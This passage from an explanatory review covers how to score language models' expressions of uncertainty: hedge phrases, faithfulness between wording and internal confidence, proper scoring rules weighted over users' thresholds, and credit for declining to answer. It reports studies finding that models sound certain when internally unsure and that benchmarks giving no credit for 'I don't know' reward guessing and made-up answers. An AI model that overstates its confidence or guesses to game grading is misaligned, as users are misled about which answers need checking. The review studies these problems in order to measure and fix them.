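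However, published tables give different values for the same phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles values for 115 phrases from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, and puts "likely" at 65.5%. A shopper who should check anything below 75% would therefore check a "likely" answer according to this table but buy according to the other. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites evidence that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common.

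A table of how people read these phrases also cannot show how often a particular model is right when it uses one. Duan and colleagues used their table to predict which answers from two models were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems. They then fitted new values to each model's record of right and wrong answers. On science questions, the fitted value of "very likely" for GPT-4o was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. The fitted values run from exactly 1 for "absolutely certain" to exactly 0 for "likely", so they are safer to read as a ranking than as success rates.

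The human table helps an evaluator predict what new users will do, and the fitted table helps predict what experienced users could gain.

### Ratings by human readers

Tables miss most of the ways a chatbot can hedge, such as "if memory serves" or "my best guess is". The alternative is to have people rate whole sentences. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* had four models write hedged answers to 200 questions, then had crowd workers rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence. Each survey included five sentences that experts had already scored, and the researchers rejected the whole survey if the worker's scores for these were too far from the experts'.

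They then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the sentence's intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removed careless ratings, such as 100 for a refusal to answer, but it must also have removed honest disagreement. They accept that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". An evaluator who wants to measure value should exclude workers who fail the test sentences but keep the remaining spread, because real users will disagree in the same way.

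Collecting ratings for every answer is slow, so the researchers trained a small model to predict them. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked for a score. The test sentences had passed the same screening, so the error is probably larger on sentences readers disagree about.

### Decisiveness scored by a language model

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge. One prompt has the model split an answer into separate claims, and another has it score how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the claim about his birth year should get the lower score.

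To test the judge, they added hedges to 300 short answers and compared its scores with human ratings of the hedges. The correlation was 0.665, compared with 0.210 for an earlier study's judge and prompt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.884 for short answers with a newer judge. But a judge that scored every phrase exactly 15 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings, so the evaluator has to check that the scores match readers' numbers before applying a threshold.

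A judge's knowledge of the subject can also distort its scores. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models how sure a named speaker was of a statement. The six models whose readings were closest to people's scored the same phrases 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. A judge with this bias would read hedged wrong answers as less confident than right answers with the same wording, so the system would seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better than it does for human readers. One precaution is to replace the claim with something the judge cannot know, such as "her boss has two pets", before scoring the wording.

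### How differently people read the same phrase

Belem and colleagues also measured how much people's readings differ. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for the probability from the speaker's point of view, in steps of five percentage points. Each person saw 14 phrases twice. On average, only 27.6% of responses to a phrase gave the most common number, and two readers chosen at random would have given the same number about 18% of the time. A person's average reading of a phrase was typically 9 percentage points from the group's average. "Possible" is especially vague, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports readings of it from 17% to 89%.

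Suppose two shoppers each face a checking cost of 2.5 and a loss of 10 from an uncaught error, so both should check any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. The chatbot tells them that a TV "probably" has 8K. One reads this as 65% and checks, while the other reads it as 85% and buys without checking.

If 70% of the chatbot's "probably" answers are right, buying without checking costs 3 on average, so the second shopper loses 0.5 by not checking. If 80% are right, buying without checking costs 2, so the first shopper loses 0.5 by checking. Unless the success rate is exactly 75%, one of them will act wrongly on the word, so making "probably" more accurate on average cannot solve the problem.

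An evaluator should apply the threshold to each reading separately and then average the costs, because the average of the two readings, 75%, describes neither shopper. For 100 "probably" answers with a 70% success rate, the total cost is 250 for a user who checks them all and 300 for one who never checks. If users are evenly split between the two readings, the average is 275.

Language models can estimate how people read a phrase on average, but not how much their readings vary. Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested matched the group's readings better than individual people did, but the models' answers clustered on fewer numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models' readings of 11 phrases with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but gave most of them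 higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which models read as about 51% and people as about 37%. If a model also uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will underestimate the risk. Some of the gap could reflect changes in how people use these words since the older studies.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what probability the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original probability by 4.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, missed by 27.7, which is worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50%.

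### Whether the words match the model's confidence

A phrase that every reader understood in the same way could still misrepresent the model's internal confidence. To measure this, Liu and colleagues generate 20 more answers to the same question and calculate the share that agree with each claim. They treat that share as the internal confidence and compare it with the judge's decisiveness score:

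faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence

Suppose an answer makes two claims, with decisiveness scores of 1.0 and 0.4 and internal confidence of 1.0 and 0.8. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 0.8. The score for a whole dataset gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1, so a system that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

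Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and average decisiveness was close to 1 even when internal confidence was very low. Using the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised average scores to between 0.50 and 0.62. The MetaFaith prompts, which instruct a model to reflect on its own confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges chose the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

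A serious weakness of this score is that a system can do well with hedges that don't help users decide which claims to check. For example, one that attached the same 50% hedge to every claim would have an average gap of 0.25 and a score of 0.75, higher than leading models typically get. An evaluator should therefore also test whether decisiveness rises with internal confidence. Liu and colleagues compared averages across datasets and prompts and found a statistically significant rise in only two of the 16 models.

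Wording can also be too cautious. Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They compared a Qwen2.5 model with a version trained further on such chains. On graduate-level questions, the further-trained version sounded more hesitant but was no less confident. Decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while internal confidence, estimated from the model's activations, went from 0.91 to 0.93. MetaFaith-style prompts barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models.

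These results depend on the confidence measure. In the same study, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word-by-word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. The scores also cover the reasoning steps, which users may not read.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always for the same level of internal confidence, and an evaluator could then infer that level from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict internal confidence on others. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on questions from a different dataset. An evaluator who makes a table matching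 a model's phrases to confidence levels should therefore use the kinds of questions its users ask.

### Long answers

In a long answer, it may be unclear what a hedge covers. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I think this TV has an 8K panel, four HDMI ports and a wall mount." "I think" could apply to the panel alone or to all three features. Even if it covers all three, a reader who takes it to mean 80% could apply that figure to the whole list or to each feature. If it applies to each feature, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 51%. A shopper who needs all three, and who checks the specifications whenever that chance is below 75%, should buy if the 80% applies to the whole list but check if it applies to each feature.

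Liu and colleagues score each claim separately, as does *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which compares each claim with the full text of the repeated answers. This shows which claims are doubtful, but the judge has to decide which claims each hedge covers, and one mistake can change several scores. Duan and colleagues instead average all the hedges in an answer. If the answer is certain about the price and doubtful about the resolution, the average is a moderate confidence that fits neither claim. An evaluator should score the claim that the user's decision depends on, and ask some readers which claims they think the hedge covers.

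### Numbers or words

When a model states a percentage, users don't have to translate a phrase into one, so the two shoppers who disagreed about "probably" would both see 70%. But the percentage may not match the model's internal confidence, and in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues the two were nearly unrelated.

Belem and colleagues cite research showing that people generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but may prefer to receive other people's as numbers. A chatbot that imitates how people talk may therefore not give users the format they want. Chaudhry and colleagues favor words, arguing that they are more intuitive, work better in speech, and can indicate where the doubt comes from, but they did not test these advantages with users.

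Neither words nor numbers are consistently more informative. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared them on hard factual questions, using discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. When the prompt told the models to hedge if unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82 with words and 0.49 with numbers, while GPT-5 scored 0.53 with words and 0.72 with numbers. An evaluator therefore has to test both formats on the system being evaluated. The scores for words came from the small model that predicts average human ratings, so they don't include the loss from readers disagreeing about what the words mean.

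## Choosing a score when users face different stakes

A developer comparing ten versions of a chatbot usually wants one number for each version. The value curves from the cost-loss model don't provide that, because two curves can cross, as they did for systems A and B. Any single score gives some users more weight than others, so the evaluator needs to know which users those are before using the score to choose a system.

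### From a decision to a score

An evaluator can turn any decision into a score in three steps:

1. Take the probability that the system stated.
2. Find the action with the lowest average loss if that probability were correct.
3. Charge the system what that action costs, given whether the answer was actually right.

For example, the shopper can check an answer for 1 and loses 10 from an uncaught error. If the stated confidence is below 90%, she checks, and the charge is 1. Otherwise she buys without checking, and the charge is 0 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong.

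This score is proper. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, checking it costs 1, and buying without checking costs 2 on average. If the system states 80%, she checks and the charge is 1. If it states 95%, she buys without checking and the expected charge rises to 2. No statement could bring the expected charge below 1, because stating the true probability already leads her to the action with the lower expected cost. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that the score is proper for any number of actions.

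The score is not strictly proper, though. If the system stated 40% instead of 80%, the shopper would still check and the charge would still be 1. One user's costs show only whether the stated confidence was on the correct side of her threshold.

To combine users, it helps to count only the cost that better information would have avoided. If she checks a right answer, she wastes C, the cost of the check. If she misses an error, she loses L but saves the check she should have made, so the avoidable cost is L − C. Dividing both by L and writing t for her threshold C/L gives:

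avoidable cost = t for a needless check, 1 − t for a missed error, and 0 otherwise

For this shopper, a needless check counts 0.1 and a missed error counts 0.9.

### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

The converse also holds when there are only two outcomes, such as right and wrong. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these avoidable losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, trace this result to Savage (1971), Schervish (1989), and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), among others.

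A graph of an honest system's expected score against the true probability of an error shows why. For one user, the line rises while she trusts the answer and falls once she starts checking, so it has a single bend at her threshold. Averaging over more users adds more bends. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the graph of every bounded proper score bends only downwards and can be built by adding up single bends. The weight on a threshold is the sharpness of the bend there (minus the second derivative).

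The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Let q be the stated probability that an answer is wrong. If the answer is right, users with a threshold t below q check needlessly and lose t each. Integrating t from 0 to q gives q²/2. If the answer is wrong, users with a threshold above q fail to check and lose 1 − t each. Integrating 1 − t from q to 1 gives (1 − q)²/2. Doubling these results gives q² and (1 − q)², the Brier penalties for a right and a wrong answer, so the weight on each threshold is 2.

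System A can serve as a check. It stated 87.5% on 80 answers and 50% on 20, with ten errors in each group.

| User's threshold | Answers she checks | Avoidable cost per answer | Contribution to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | all 100 | 0.8t | 0.0125 |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | the 20 at 50% | 0.1 | 0.0750 |
| 0.5 and above | none | 0.2(1 − t) | 0.0500 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1375** |

In the middle row, users miss ten errors, with a loss of 1 − t each, and check ten right answers, with a loss of t each. The combined loss is 10 for 100 answers, or 0.1 per answer, whatever the threshold. The total is 0.1375, the same as the Brier score calculated directly.

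The same breakdown shows why A beat B, whose Brier score was 0.1467. Thresholds below 0.18 contribute 0.0239 to A's score and 0.0182 to B's, so B is better for those users. Thresholds from 0.18 to 0.5 contribute 0.0636 to A's and 0.0785 to B's, so A is better there, and by a larger margin. Thresholds above 0.5 contribute 0.05 to each, because those users never check an answer from either system. More than a third of each score therefore comes from users for whom the choice between A and B makes no difference.

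### The weights in common metrics

The *logarithmic score*, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. *Accuracy* here means the share of answers that the system correctly classifies as right or wrong, if a stated confidence of at least 50% counts as predicting "right". The table gives accuracy as an error rate so that lower is better for every measure.

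| Metric | Weight on threshold t | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 0.1375 | 0.1467 |
| Logarithmic score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 0.440 | 0.435 |
| Error rate (1 − accuracy) | all on t = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ECE | no weights exist | 0 | 0 |

A has the better Brier score, B has the better logarithmic score, and the other two metrics do not distinguish between them. All the metrics score the same answers and outcomes, so their results differ only because they weight users differently.

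The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. Thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 together get slightly more weight than those between 0.1 and 0.5. The score therefore heavily penalizes mistakes made with near certainty. If a system states 99.9% instead of 99% on a wrong answer, its Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.998, but its logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. This may suit a nurse checking drug doses, who might accept hundreds of checks to avoid missing one error. But one such mistake can also outweigh all the other answers. If one of B's 25 answers at 100% had been wrong, B's logarithmic score would have been infinite.

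Accuracy gives weight only to users for whom a missed error is exactly as bad as a needless check. A shopper with a threshold of 0.1 gets none, so a system could become much better or worse for her without any change in its accuracy.

Schneider and colleagues call all these weightings "pathological", including the Brier score's equal weights. That seems too harsh for equal weights, but they are still a strange description of most users. Half the weight goes to people who check only when an answer is more likely wrong than right. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios for decisions such as gritting roads and loading extra fuel. All of them are 0.125 or less, while seven-eighths of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 0.125. The mismatch may be smaller for chatbots, but nobody chose the weights to match chatbot users.

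### Why calibration error is not an average over users

Schneider and colleagues call a metric *decision-aligned* with a family of decisions if those decisions can be weighted so that the metric ranks systems exactly as their weighted average loss across the decisions would, including ties. The weights cannot depend on the outcomes. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and accuracy meet this condition for yes/no decisions, with the weights in the table. No set of weights makes ECE meet it.

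When a user decides about each answer separately, her loss on an answer depends only on its stated confidence and whether it was right. Averaging over many users doesn't change this. So if a system changes its confidence in one answer, the other answers can't affect whether the average loss goes up or down, though they can affect whether ECE does.

Suppose four answers belong to the same ECE group, and three of them are right. The system raises its confidence in one of the right answers from 72% to 78%. If it stated 76% for the other three, the group's average confidence goes from 75% to 76.5%, and the calibration error rises from 0 to 1.5 points. If it stated 74% for the other three, the average goes from 73.5% to 75%, and the error falls from 1.5 points to 0. In both cases, no user is worse off, because more confidence in a right answer can only prevent a needless check.

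The same argument rules out metrics based on ranking, such as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Changing one answer's confidence affects these metrics only if the answer moves past others in the ranking, so the effect depends on the confidence the system stated for its other answers.

The argument assumes that users take answers one at a time. But if a fact-checker has time to check only 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, whether she checks one depends on how doubtful the others are. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven standard classification metrics they study, including the Brier score, is decision-aligned with choices of this kind. The Brier score depends on the confidence stated for every answer, while the fact-checker is affected only by which 20 are ranked most doubtful. For such users, an evaluator should count the errors among the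 answers they would select.

### Choosing the weights deliberately

If every decision-aligned metric implies a set of weights, an evaluator can choose the weights first and build the metric from them. Schneider and colleagues call metrics built this way *prior-weighted utility metrics*. The evaluator specifies the decision, chooses a distribution over thresholds and averages the loss over that distribution. For yes/no decisions, the metric is always proper, and it is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight.

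They suggest setting the peak of the distribution from one fact about the users, such as that a missed error is roughly ten times as bad as a needless check. The more the evaluator can trust that fact, the narrower the distribution should be. Their default for yes/no decisions is Beta(2, 10), which peaks at 0.1 and has 90% of its weight between 0.033 and 0.364. A missed error is 29 times as bad as a needless check at the lower end of that range and 1.7 times as bad at the upper end.

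With these weights, the average avoidable loss is 0.0834 for system A and 0.0820 for system B, as a share of the loss from an uncaught error. B is slightly better, although A has the better Brier score. But if the peak moves to 0.2, using a Beta(3, 9) distribution, the avoidable losses are 0.0952 for A and 0.1066 for B, so A is clearly better. Schneider and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with at least one altered distribution. In this example, an evaluator who reported only the first result would recommend B based on a guess about where the peak is.

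To test the idea, they trained ten classification models on each of five public datasets, then ranked the models by each metric and by the payoff from using their predictions. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half of all pairs of models are in the same order, and −1 for opposite rankings. For yes/no decisions, the median tau per dataset, averaged across the five datasets, was 0.71 for the new metric, 0.61 for the logarithmic score, 0.58 for the Brier score and 0.39 for ECE.

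This test favoured the new metric, because the researchers drew the users' thresholds from the same distribution that the metric used. Even so, the two standard proper scores did nearly as well. The metric remained among the best when the researchers moved the peak of the users' thresholds to 0.2, 0.5 and even 0.9, which is stronger evidence for it. It also agreed best with payoffs in a study of credit approval, where each customer's loan determined the costs, even though one of the two datasets had thresholds very different from the assumed ones.

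Matching the metric to the decision did not always produce a reliable ranking. When the decision was to select a few cases from a large pool, the matching metric's median agreement with payoffs ranged from −0.11 on one dataset to 1.00 on another.

The wind-power study is closer to a real business decision. A wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and may have to pay a penalty if it produces more or less than it bid, so it can be better not to bid when the forecast is very uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained ten forecasting models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated what each would have earned one Belgian farm in December. They resampled the month's 31 days 100 times to see how much the results depended on particular days.

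| Metric | Median agreement with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| First new metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second new metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

A median of 0.16 means that a new metric ranked 58% of model pairs in the order of their earnings, compared with 50% expected by chance. ECE ranked 38% in that order. Every interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the new metrics pick the more profitable model more often than chance, or more often than mean squared error, which ignores stated uncertainty. The study is still a reason not to assume that a forecasting model with a better ECE or logarithmic score will earn more. It covers only one farm and one month, so it can't show how often that assumption fails.

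### Guarantees that hold for every user

Another approach avoids weights by seeking guarantees that hold for all users. Kleinberg and colleagues motivate it with the example of a forecaster that has a good Brier score but makes some users worse off.

Their example translates easily to a chatbot. Suppose 50 of its 100 answers are wrong. It states 0% confidence in 40 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, and 100% confidence in the rest. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. But the shopper loses 1 for each check and 10 for each uncaught error. If the chatbot always stated 50%, she would check everything and lose 100. If she follows its confident statements, she loses 50 by checking 50 answers and 100 from the ten errors she misses, or 150 in total. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper score can rule out this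 kind of harm.

Their alternative, *U-calibration error*, is the most that any user could lose by following the system instead of relying on its overall accuracy. It only considers users whose payoffs stay within a fixed range, since multiplying the stakes could otherwise make anyone's loss arbitrarily large. An evaluator does not have to examine every possible decision, because the largest loss at any single threshold is at least half of the true maximum. If U-calibration error is zero, relative economic value is never negative for a user who takes the percentages at face value.

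Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter comparison. Their *calibration decision loss* is the most that any user with payoffs in a fixed range, again, could gain if someone replaced each stated percentage with the actual success rate of the answers that received it. For a single user, this gain is how much more value they would get from the percentages if they had learned how to read them instead of taking them at face value.

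Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure how much miscalibration harms a particular user's decisions. Suppose a system states 40% confidence on half its answers, of which 20% are right, and 60% on the other half, of which 80% are right. Its ECE is 0.2. A user who trusts any answer above 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration, since correct percentages would lead her to the same actions. But a user who needs 70% confidence checks the answers marked 60%, although she should trust them because 80% of them are right.

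Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss always lies between ECE squared and twice ECE. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, an ECE of 0.2 means the worst-affected user loses between 0.04 and 0.4 per decision. So when ECE is very low, no user is seriously misled, even though ECE isn't an average of users' losses.

A system can have zero U-calibration error and still have some calibration decision loss. Suppose a chatbot states 75% confidence in answers that are always right and 25% in answers that are always wrong. Nobody does worse using these percentages than using the chatbot's overall accuracy. But someone who needs 90% confidence to skip a check will check every right answer unnecessarily, which they wouldn't do if the chatbot had correctly stated 100%.

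*Decision calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a weaker requirement because it covers only a chosen set of decisions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) uses a version in which the evaluator groups answers by the action they lead to and checks that the average stated probability in each group matches how often the event occurred.

Suppose a system states 60% confidence on 50 answers, 80% of which are right, and 80% confidence on another 50, 60% of which are right. A user who checks everything below 90% checks all 100. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the system is decision-calibrated for her, despite an ECE of 0.2. It is far from decision-calibrated for a user who checks only answers below 70%, because she checks the answers that are 80% accurate and trusts those that are 60% accurate.

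*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* proves that when a forecast passes this test and a user knows nothing more about its errors, no strategy has a better worst case than acting on the forecast at face value. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) combines decision calibration with a second condition to limit how much users with many different loss functions could regret following the forecasts.

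### Why a guarantee may not rank two systems

All three measures concern the harm from misleading percentages, which a system can avoid without being informative. Systems A and B have zero error on all three, as does a system that states 80% for every answer. A and B each help some users, but users learn only the system's overall accuracy from a constant 80%. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a similar example of two calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative.

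Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that guarantees about calibration extend to all users but comparisons of informativeness do not. They prove that if a forecaster's calibration error approaches zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score. They also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which is at least as informative as the other under the Brier score but less informative under another proper score. A and B are such a pair, since the Brier and logarithmic scores rank them differently.

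Miscalibrated systems are also hard to rank this way. The maximum loss over all possible users may occur at a threshold that no real user has. The bounds for two systems can also overlap. An ECE of 0.05 allows a calibration decision loss anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.1, and an ECE of 0.03 allows anything from 0.0009 to 0.06, so the system with the lower ECE could have the larger decision loss. Schneider and colleagues similarly object to guarantees that hold only up to a tolerance, because two systems may differ by less than the tolerance.

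An evaluator also can't reliably estimate calibration decision loss from a sample, however large, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a system never states the same probability twice, each probability has only one outcome, so its "actual success rate" is either 0% or 100%. In their example, a perfectly calibrated system appears to have a loss of at least 1/9. They propose a new measure for users who round the stated probabilities before acting, so that each rounded value has many outcomes. Chatbots that state whole percentages already do some of this rounding, but the evaluator still needs enough answers at each percentage.

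### Which score to use

If the evaluator knows the stakes, the best score is the user's average cost. For example, a company whose staff use a chatbot to look up part numbers can find out how much a check and a wrong order cost. Those costs determine when an answer is worth checking, so no other threshold needs any weight. If the candidate systems make different numbers of mistakes, the score should be the total cost, not only the avoidable part.

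Sometimes the stakes are known only through results, as when a retailer can see its profits but can't write down a threshold. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to weight a proper score so that it matches the results of the actual task. They tested this on forecasts of quantities, so an evaluator would have to validate the method separately for right-or-wrong answers.

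If the evaluator knows only a range of stakes, the weights should cover that range. The simplest choice is to weight all thresholds inside the range equally and ignore those outside it. For thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, this gives an average avoidable loss of 0.085 for A and 0.069 for B, so B is better for these users even though A has the better Brier score. The evaluator should publish the value curve alongside this average.

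If the stakes are unknown, the evaluator should first test whether one system is at least as good as the other for every user, using DeGroot and Fienberg's method if both are calibrated and equally accurate. If neither system is at least as good for every user, the guarantees can serve as a minimum standard. Some users would be better off ignoring the percentages from a system with a large U-calibration error, so the developer should relabel them before release. The Brier score is a reasonable default for choosing among the systems that meet the standard, as long as the evaluator states that it weights every threshold equally and checks whether the logarithmic score produces the same ranking.

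Schneider and colleagues respond to the objection that choosing weights brings the evaluator's judgement into what should be a measurement. They argue that the standard metrics already depend on such judgements, which evaluators leave unstated. For example, an evaluator who reports accuracy gives weight only to users with a threshold of one half.

The reply is correct, but a standard metric still has an advantage. A developer who can choose the weights can choose ones that favour its own system, whereas nobody designed the Brier score to favour a particular chatbot. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They advise evaluators to set the weights from knowledge of the decision, never to tune them on the results, to report standard metrics alongside the new ones, and to cover at least two kinds of decision. For a commercial chatbot, someone other than the developer could choose the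 weights.

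## Scoring systems that may decline to answer

The scores described so far require a stated probability for every answer, and a chatbot that says "I don't know" doesn't give one. It has in effect applied a confidence threshold for the user, who then has to look the fact up elsewhere. The evaluator must decide how many points to give a refusal, and that choice determines how confident a system should be before it answers.

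Most tests score a refusal the same as a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A system with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Guessing has the higher average score at any confidence above zero, so a system tuned for this test should never decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any right-or-wrong grading that gives refusals no credit. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

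### The threshold a penalty implies

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k. A system with confidence c expects c − k(1 − c) points from answering, which is more than 0 when:

c > k/(1 + k)

The same formula shows which users a penalty suits. If the chatbot declines, the shopper looks up the specification at a cost of C. A right answer saves her C. A wrong answer that she trusts costs her L instead of C, leaving her worse off by L − C. The penalty that matches her stakes is therefore (L − C)/C.

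| Penalty k | Answer only above | Cost of looking it up, as a share of the loss from an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.10 |

The shopper who can check in ten minutes needs a penalty of 9, while the one who has to make a half-hour phone call needs a penalty of about 2.3, which implies a threshold of 70%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading represents the user in the top row, for whom looking up the answer is as bad as being wrong.

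### Stating the threshold in the instructions

Kalai and colleagues propose including the threshold, which they call a *confidence target*, and the penalty for a mistake in each question's instructions. With a 75% target, for example, the system would be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The penalty would be t/(1 − t), where t is the target. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also announced penalties for wrong answers.

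Many earlier tests of made-up answers penalized errors without telling the system the penalty. The system has to guess how cautious to be, and no imperfect system can be best under every penalty. If the instructions state a confidence target, one system can be best at every target by declining whenever its chance of being right is below it. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Evaluators can check it by asking the same questions with several targets. Answers a system gives at a 50% target but withholds at 75% should be right between 50% and 75% of the time.

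*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also recommends adding the targets to established benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, and not only to specialist ones. Otherwise, a developer whose model is ranked mainly on right-or-wrong tests would still gain from training it to guess. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title.

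The proposal leaves open which threshold to use. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because harms vary with the problem and the user, so they are content with somewhat arbitrary thresholds. A good result therefore shows that a system can apply a given threshold, but not how it behaves for a shopper who never mentions one. A shop that knows its customers' costs could address this by putting a threshold in the chatbot's standing instructions and testing it with those instructions in place. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors as equally serious.

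Test designers have adopted parts of the idea. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now runs the exam's multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. The firm's own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, penalises errors but doesn't state the penalty.

### Rejection cost, selective risk and coverage

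*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces the cost-based approach for withholding answers back to Chow's 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a character it was unsure of, at a fixed cost. If accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting any answer costs γ, the best rule is to reject when the probability of error is above γ. This is the cost-loss rule with γ = C/L.

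The average cost has two ingredients. *Coverage* is the share of answers accepted, and *selective risk* is the average cost of those answers, which here is their error rate:

average cost = selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage)

System A from the earlier example stated 87.5% confidence on 80 answers and 50% on 20, with ten errors in each group. A user with γ = 0.3 accepts the 80 answers and rejects the rest. Coverage is 0.8, selective risk is 0.125, and the average loss is 0.16, with 0.1 from errors and 0.06 from rejections. Multiplying this by 100 answers and a loss of 10 per error gives the 160 calculated earlier.

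When γ is unknown, researchers often plot selective risk against coverage as the user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarises the plot in one number, and lower is better. It depends only on which answers are right and how confidence ranks them. If system A stated 99% instead of 87.5% and 95% instead of 50%, the ranking and the area would stay the same. But a user with γ = 0.3 who trusted these numbers would now accept all 100 answers, and her total loss would rise from 160 to 200.

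Estienne and colleagues found this insensitivity in VGG19, an image classifier that was overconfident on a standard set of small photographs. Recalibrating it reduced its ECE from 0.050 to 0.013 but barely changed its AURC, which went from 0.0075 to 0.0081. AURC is still a reasonable measure for a company that will choose its own cut-off from past results, because the company never reads the confidence score as a probability. A member of the public has little other way to interpret the score.

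### Averaging over rejection costs

Estienne and colleagues propose a replacement, ECUAS ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"). It assumes that each user reads the stated confidence as a probability and applies Chow's rule, then averages the resulting cost over all values of γ. It is therefore a proper score, built in the same way as the threshold averages in the previous section. It also penalizes errors that no statement of confidence could have prevented, so an evaluator can use it to compare systems that give different answers. Estienne and colleagues warn against using ECE, the Brier score or discrimination for such comparisons, because a system can do well on those just by making mistakes that are easy to spot.

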